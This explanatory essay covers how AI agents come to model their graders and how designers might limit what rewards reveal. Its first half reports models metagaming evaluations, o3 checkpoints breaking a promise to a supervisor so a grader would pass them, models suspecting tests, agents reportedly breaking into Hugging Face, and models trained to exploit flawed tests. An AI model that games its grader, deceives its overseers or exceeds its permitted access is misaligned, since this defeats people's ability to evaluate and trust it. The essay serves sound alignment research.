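A model can also recognise that it is being tested but misjudge what the scorer wants. In an alignment evaluation where the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction, it may recognise the kind of test and still conclude that it will score best by following every instruction. The model can guess from its pretraining knowledge who might be scoring it and what such people usually want, but not what this particular scorer wants.

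Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI manually confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the actual setting. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased during the training of models newer than o3. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. METR reported that August that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how their evaluation's scorer worked.

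### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's chain of thought may not reveal why it acted, because the model can mention the grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether their behaviour changed too.

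Højmark and colleagues decided against simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt, for two reasons. The beliefs they wanted to test were false and often absurd, such as the idea that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of quotation mark, so a model would probably not believe them just from reading them. A capable model might also recognise the statement as a test and do whatever it thought the evaluator wanted.

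They did try the easier method, and the results support these worries. The models often ignored the stated preferences and just wrote the code unless the prompt also included an instruction to consider each party's wishes. With that instruction, both the early and the late o3 checkpoints tended to favor the grader's wishes, but neither did so consistently more than the other.

GPT-5.5, a later model with safety training, was even less consistent. When the user's message described the conflict, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When the researchers added one line naming the task "subtle_bug", the gaps became −9 and −5. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 wrote, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?"

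So Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs by finetuning, which means training a finished model a little further:

1. They described a world in which the grader prefers one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and another party prefers the opposite style. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
2. A language model expanded each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts. The documents describe what the party prefers but never show an AI system acting on it.
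3. They finetuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks, with no mention of anybody's preferences.

The measure is the gap

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f),

where R is how often the model's code has feature f, G is the grader and D is the other party. The subscripts show which style each prefers, with ¬f for the opposite of f. Suppose a model uses double quotation marks 90% of the time when the grader likes them and the users don't, and 30% of the time when the preferences are swapped. The gap is then 60 points in the grader's favour.

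The experiments include a second party because models generalise from one person's wishes to another's. In early experiments with only one party, Højmark and colleagues used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After finetuning on documents about EU law's preferred style, the model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A model that wants to please its users might likewise assume that they want whatever the grader rewards. If the documents describe the users as wanting the opposite, the model can't please both the users and the grader.

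Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, all from before safety training, and tested the finetuned copies on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap between the grader and each other party grew in the grader's favour over training, while the gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on simple Python problems but mixed on two of the other evaluations.

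### A promise to a supervisor

Hardly anyone cares about quotation marks, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment using honesty instead. In one scenario, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but it gets permission to use the tool only by promising a supervisor that it never will. It therefore can't finish the task without breaking its promise.

One set of documents said the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

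| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before finetuning, so the first set of documents didn't teach it to break promises. The second set changed its behavior much more, making it keep its promise in most cases even though its developer's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. Both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents brought honesty to mind regardless of who they said wanted it.

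One transcript shows how a late checkpoint could reach the decision. It recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, citing a "doc snippet" that was not in its prompt. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, but reasoned that unit tests would fail and the grader would mark the answer as a fail, so it made the promise and used the tool. Højmark and colleagues say they cherry-picked this transcript, so it shows only that such reasoning occurs.

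In Log Falsification, the late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one to what it had learned about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour on one style of code rose from 33 to 86 points for the first model and from 2 to 15 for the second. This fits Redwood's impression that the training had affected the first model more. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party for two of them on nearly every evaluation. The third, which was supposed to please users, leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four evaluations. They attribute this to the weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader beforehand.

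### How far to trust the result

Conclusions drawn from the finetuned model apply to the original only if the documents changed the intended beliefs and little else. Højmark and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but they didn't compare the two models broadly on unrelated tasks. They also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If the method showed no gap in a new model, the recipe might have failed, or the model's beliefs about its grader might not affect its behavior.

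In their chains of thought, the finetuned models mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than those of any other party, which they almost never mentioned. This is hard to interpret, because the grader might matter more to them, or a coding task might bring graders to mind more readily than EU law or company leadership. The late checkpoint also recalled the documents more often than the early one. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the increase over training.

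One critic objected that it was odd to set the grader against a company leadership with strong opinions about quotation marks. The critic also objected that the checkpoints hadn't yet had the safety training that might make them side with the leadership. The honesty experiment partly addresses the first objection, because a leadership that demands honesty is believable. On the second, the open model gpt-oss-120b had already had safety training and still leaned towards the grader. The critic also noted that the study measures behaviour and doesn't look inside the networks.

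The evidence that the gap grows comes from a single training run, and mostly from short coding tasks. The method also can't show why a model follows its grader, because the gap would be the same whether the model pursued approval for its own sake or to avoid retraining.

### Beliefs about rewards without rewards in view

The late checkpoint had no reward value in its input when it broke its promise. It had learned about the grader during finetuning, and its tendency to act on that knowledge had grown during earlier training. The models that speculated about hidden tests mostly had no reward value in their input either. Their ideas about scoring came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, and the scenario itself. A reward-blind policy can therefore have detailed beliefs about whoever rewards it.

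*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of their study, cites similar evidence from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to the longer account, the monitor found such signs even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. Here too, the model didn't need to read a score to be aware of a grader, though being aware of a grader isn't the same as obeying it.

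These studies therefore don't measure what a language agent learns by reading its rewards. Of these experiments, only the one with odd and even numbers relies on a visible reward, and it lacks a history of results. To test this directly, researchers could give one copy of a model the full library report, a second copy only the total of 0.78, and a third no feedback. They could then ask each copy to write a new function for the same library, such as one that schedules return reminders, and check whether the function avoids days when the library is closed. To check whether the copies were responding to the name of the failed test, the researchers could repeat the experiment with an uninformative name such as "test_7".

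## Can designers limit what the rewards reveal, and at what cost?

The developer of the library code could have given her agent only the total of 0.78, or no score at all. Some researchers would see advantages in that. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that AI safety researchers should work more on systems that don't model people. They worry mainly about models of how people evaluate things, such as predictions of which designs an inspector will approve. A reward rule is also a way of evaluating things, so an agent that reconstructs one from its rewards has begun to build such a model.

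### Why keep an agent ignorant of people?

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a city's public transport. Before anyone relies on it, people try it on invented cities and check whether the designs look good. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what people approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, so the check is no longer independent. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes the test a worse measure of what the student knows, especially at high scores.

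They also expect bugs to be more dangerous in a system that knows more about people. A sign error in a puzzle-solving system might make it avoid solving puzzles, but the same error in a system built around human preferences could make it pursue whatever people most want to avoid. A good psychological model would also make it easier for a system to manipulate people, and a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

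The obvious objection is that most useful tasks are about people. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that such tasks are hard to specify without referring to human preferences, and that modelling people may sometimes be the best way to perform well. They point out that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. Oversight is another difficulty, because a system trained to reason in ways people approve of will probably learn something about those people. Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their own arguments as decisive.

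Hiding rewards from a language model is of limited use, because it has already read a great deal about people. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI trained in a procedurally generated world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Hiding rewards therefore makes the most sense for agents like RL² and AdA, which know little about their designers to begin with.

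### Withholding the reward

The simplest way to limit what rewards reveal is to keep them out of the agent's input. The agent then can't read any shaping term or penalty, though it can still learn about its designers from when its episodes end. Its weights also reflect the rewards that trained it, and the o3 checkpoints speculated about graders without seeing a score.

Limiting what the rewards reveal prevents the agent from using them to adapt to a new task. In a bandit problem the agent then fails, as Wang and colleagues' meta-learner did.

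Language agents may lose much less when designers limit the rewards they see. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested six models on four benchmarks, with earlier attempts and their rewards in the context. The models improved almost as much when the researchers flipped, randomised or removed the rewards as when they left them intact. This was true even when the prompt told the model to explore, to exploit what had worked, or to reason about the rewards. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models read the rewards but that the effect is small, and that designers of agent memory should perhaps worry more about which examples the memory contains than about their rewards.

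By contrast, removing the rewards hurt the models that Song and colleagues tested, and accurate feedback helped those that Monea and colleagues tested. The studies used different tasks and models, so a designer would do best to delete the rewards from her own agent's prompts and measure the difference in performance. Even if performance stayed the same, the agent might still have learned something about her from the rewards.

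A designer can also let software use the rewards and show the agent only the result. Monea and colleagues got the best performance when the context contained only correct answers. Every remaining answer then has the same feedback, so deleting that feedback would probably barely affect performance.

The selection itself still reveals information. Suppose the software keeps only the corridor episodes that earned at least 0.8. Some of the remaining episodes might include extra moves between cells 0 and 1, but none would include a second visit to cell 2. An agent could infer that somebody objects to extra visits to cell 2, though not how strongly.

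### Shaped training, plain rewards afterwards

A designer could give the full reward to the learning algorithm and only the task outcome to the agent. On the straight walk down the corridor, the agent would read 0, 0, 0 and 1, while the algorithm that adjusts its weights would use 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7.

Two studies of meta-reinforcement learning came close to this, although their purpose was to make training easier, not to hide anything. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies*, Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots to push the right block to a target, or to drive or walk to a hidden goal. During training, the reward at each step was minus the remaining distance, which gave the robots constant guidance. In the tests, they got a reward only for reaching the goal or coming very close to it.

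Gupta and colleagues report that the exploration strategies carried over well when the rewards changed from shaped to sparse. But their method, MAESN, adapts to a new task by using rewards to update a few numbers that steer the policy, and its network never takes rewards as input. They also tested RL², whose network does take rewards as input, with the same change, and it explored less effectively. They attribute this to RL² making a fresh random choice at every step, whereas MAESN picks a random plan and follows it for an episode. The unfamiliar rewards in RL²'s input might also have hurt it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

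PEARL is a better test because part of it reads rewards. In *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) built it around an encoder, a network that uses past transitions and their rewards to estimate which task the agent is in. The agent draws one guess from this estimate, acts on it for a whole episode, and then updates the estimate. Hoppmann and Scholz call PEARL a landmark, and other researchers often use it as a benchmark.

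In one experiment, a simulated robot had to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle. It trained on 100 goals with shaped rewards. On 100 new goals, it received a reward only inside a small circle around the goal. PEARL began to adapt after about five attempts on average and eventually outperformed MAESN. PEARL needed about 1 million training steps, compared with MAESN's 100 million.

So a reward-reading agent can do well when its designers remove the shaping after training. But Rakelly and colleagues don't specify which reward the encoder read during training in this experiment. The agent could learn from the shaping in its input until the tests began, but only if the encoder read the shaped reward rather than the sparse one. PEARL would make it easy to separate the two rewards, because it already draws the encoder's data separately from the data that trains the policy. A designer could store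 both rewards for every step and send one to the encoder and the other to policy training.

Some of the shaping would still affect the weights. PEARL's encoder learns from errors in the system's estimates of future reward, which include whatever terms the designer put in the training reward. If she penalised wet floors in every training task, the finished agent might avoid them without ever reading a penalty.

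Hiding penalties causes a more serious problem than hiding shaping. Shaping is only guidance, but an agent may need to know about a penalty to behave well. Suppose the wet floor is in a different cell in each building and the agent can't see water. If its input contains only task outcomes, it can't find out which cell to avoid.

Some designers can do without the shaping. In *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021) trained a version of PEARL on sparse rewards alone. Like AMAGO's software, theirs turns failed attempts into successes by replacing the original goal with a place the robot did reach. AMAGO has the goal in its input, but PEARL has to infer the task from several transitions, so Packer and colleagues had to give every transition in a training batch the same replacement goal. The simplest way was to take all the transitions from one episode.

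In the reported navigation experiments, the method performed about as well as training with shaped rewards, on tasks where earlier methods had needed shaping. It leaves no shaping for the agent to discover. However, it requires software that can work out what the reward would have been for a different goal, which is easy for a location and much harder for something like a well-written essay.

### Comparisons in place of numbers

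Designers can also replace rewards with preferences. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that never receive a reward as input. In one version, the context contains pairs of actions, with the better action in each pair labeled. In the other, it contains two whole trajectories and a label for the better one.

They tested the models on new tasks in Dark Room, where the agent looks for a hidden goal on a grid, and on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. They compared the models with a decision-pretrained transformer that had rewards in its context.

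- In Dark Room, the model with rewards did best overall. The models with preferences between actions matched it only when the context came from an agent that was already good at the task.
- On the robot arm, a model trained directly on preferences between actions consistently beat the model with rewards.
- Preferences between whole trajectories worked less well than preferences between actions, though the models still did considerably better than an agent that trained from scratch on the new task for 1,000 episodes.

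The robot arm result doesn't show that preferences are more informative than rewards, because the two models also had different training targets. The winning model learned from the preferences themselves, while the reward model learned to copy optimal actions. Dong and colleagues suggest that such action labels are less useful when actions are continuous. Preferences also require a lot of labelling. They generated 5,000 labelled pairs of trajectories for each training task, using a hidden reward rule in place of human judges.

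That hidden rule determines what the labels leak. For two actions a and a′ in state s, the probability that the label favours a is

P(a preferred to a′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))),

where Q is the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Potential-based shaping lowers both values by the same amount, so it has no effect on the labels.

Penalties do affect the labels. In cell 3 of the corridor, moving right is worth 0.2 more than moving left, entirely because of the penalty on cell 2. The label therefore favours moving right about 55% of the time, instead of 50% without the penalty. In 400 comparisons, the agent should see about 220 labels for moving right instead of 200, a difference of two standard errors.

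Labels on whole trajectories depend on total reward, so they also hide shaping if both trajectories start in the same state and the potentials cancel at the end. If the trajectories start in states with different potentials, the labels partly reflect that difference.

If real people supply the preferences, the agent doesn't see the output of a reward rule, so it can't learn how the designer built her reward. But it may learn more directly what people like. For someone who shares Kumar and Garrabrant's worries, this could be worse than showing the agent the reward numbers, because they want to avoid a model that predicts human choices.

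### Blurring the numbers

A designer who wants to keep rewards in the input can make them less precise. The table shows what the agent would read in the corridor if she kept only the sign of each reward, rounded each reward to the nearest whole number, or doubled it.

| Move | Original reward | Sign only | Rounded | Doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
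| 1 to 2 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 to 1 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 2 | −0.3 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

If an agent sees only the signs of its rewards, the round trip between cells 2 and 3 adds up to zero, which hides the penalty there. But the round trip between cells 1 and 2 adds up to −2, so the agent could still tell that something is wrong with cell 2. It couldn't tell a penalty of 0.2 from one of 20, so it couldn't judge whether a detour was worthwhile. It also couldn't distinguish finishing the task from taking a step in the right direction.

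In the corridor, rounding completely hides what the designer added. The agent reads 0 for every move except the last, as it would if the designer had added nothing. Rounding works less well on HalfCheetah, the simulated runner whose reward is its speed minus 0.1 times its squared action size. When the squared action size is 1.5, the rounded reward jumps from 1 to 2 as the speed passes 1.65 metres per second. When it is 3.5, the jump comes at 1.85 metres per second. The agent can work out the weight of 0.1 from these two thresholds.

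Doubling every reward hides almost nothing, because the penalty is still a fifth of the task reward and the loops still reveal it. Doubling needn't make training much harder either, since Moeini and colleagues describe a method for training on tasks with very different reward scales, using objectives that don't depend on the size of the return.

Random noise hides more at first, but it averages out. Suppose the designer adds noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to every reward the agent reads. After n visits to the same transition, the standard error of the agent's estimate of the mean reward is

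1 / √n.

After 400 visits the standard error is 0.05, so a penalty of 0.2 is four times as large. To detect the penalty from a round trip, the agent has to add two estimates that each have this error, which raises the standard error to about 0.07, but the penalty is still nearly three times as large.

The noise also makes the task harder to learn. By the same standard of four standard errors, the agent needs 16 visits to notice a task reward of 1, which it would notice on the first visit without noise. The smaller penalty takes 400 visits, 25 times as many, so noise hides small terms better than large ones. A transformer whose context holds only a few episodes may never have 400 visits to average. But if the penalty is in the same place in every training task, training can average out the noise and encode the penalty in the network's weights.

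The designer could add noise that repetition can't average out by inventing a random potential Ψ for each cell, keeping it fixed throughout the task, and adding γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to every reward the agent reads. This is potential-based shaping, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent could recover only the sum of the real and random potentials. If the random ones range from −10 to 10, steps of 0.1 in the real ones are almost impossible to detect. The agent would lose any hint that the real potentials gave about the way to the exit, and the penalty on cell 2 would still show up in every loop.

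### Guidance in the starting values

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that a learner that starts with the potentials as its Q-values makes the same updates as one that receives shaping. A designer can therefore sometimes put her guidance into the starting values instead of the rewards.

The corridor shows why this works. The shaped learner starts with Q-values of 0. Each learner changes its estimate in proportion to its temporal-difference error, which in Q-learning is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the current estimate. Suppose both learners make their first move from cell 1 to cell 2:

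- The shaped learner receives −0.1 and has no other values yet, so its error is −0.1 + 0 − 0 = −0.1.
- The other learner receives −0.2. It already values cell 2 at 0.2 and cell 1 at 0.1, so its error is −0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1.

The errors are equal, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount. Their estimates still differ by Φ(s) in every state, so the next errors are equal too, and so on for as long as the learners have the same experiences.

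The proof covers Q-learning, and Wiewiora says the result extends to Sarsa and similar methods. The two learners behave alike only if they also choose actions based solely on the differences between Q-values, as most learners do. For tasks with discrete states, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values instead of changing the rewards. Shaping may still have advantages in continuous tasks.

Later work is more cautious about the equivalence. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls its conditions "unrealistically strict" and cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up learners that build a model of their environment. Müller and Kudenko note that good starting values aren't always easy to set, so they adjust the potentials instead to get the same benefit.

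Most agents that read their own rewards, including RL², have no table of Q-values, so a designer couldn't give them new starting values for each task.

The method fits algorithm distillation better, because the original learners can have such a table even though the transformer imitating them doesn't. The transformer would then read histories with no shaping in the rewards. Those histories would still show learners drifting towards the exit before they had earned anything there, and the transformer might copy this. If the potentials differed from task to task, the transformer would also lose its best clue to which way each learner would move next.

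Moving the shaping out of the rewards makes the penalty easier to spot. On the straight walk, the agent would read 0, −0.2, 0 and 1. The −0.2 appears on its own, so the agent would no longer have to walk in loops to separate the penalty from the shaping. A designer who most wants to hide her penalties should therefore leave the shaping in the rewards.

### Reasons to show more

Hiding the parts of a reward also hides the designer's mistakes. Suppose she gets the sign of the penalty wrong, so that entering cell 2 adds 0.2 to the reward. An agent that reads only totals gets 0.3 for stepping into cell 2 and −0.1 for stepping back, so it can earn 0.2 per round trip. A language agent that also reads the line "Wet floor penalty: 0.2" could notice that a penalty shouldn't be positive and tell somebody.

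Labeling the reward helps only if the agent is built to pursue what the designer meant. An agent built on inverse reward design is, because it treats the written reward as evidence of her wishes. An agent built only to maximize its total reward would use the label to find the bug faster.

Labelled feedback could also help an agent learn, though the direct evidence is modest. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a way to train models that work with images and text. When a model answers a question wrongly, the software gives it a report of its mistakes and asks it to correct them. Across eight benchmarks, models trained with these reports averaged 66.67, compared with 66.35 for models asked to correct their answers without a report. The reports helped on six benchmarks and hurt on two. The information given to the grader made a bigger difference. The average fell to 64.71 when the grader saw only the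 final answer to each question instead of a full solution.

Designers may be able to tell an agent what they want without revealing how they test for it, just as a teacher can hand out the syllabus and keep the exam questions secret. The library developer could explain that fines shouldn't build up on days when nobody can return a book, but keep the names and dates of her tests to herself. The agent would learn more about what she wants than it could from a score of 0.78. Because the tests would stay hidden, passing them would still be good evidence that the code works.
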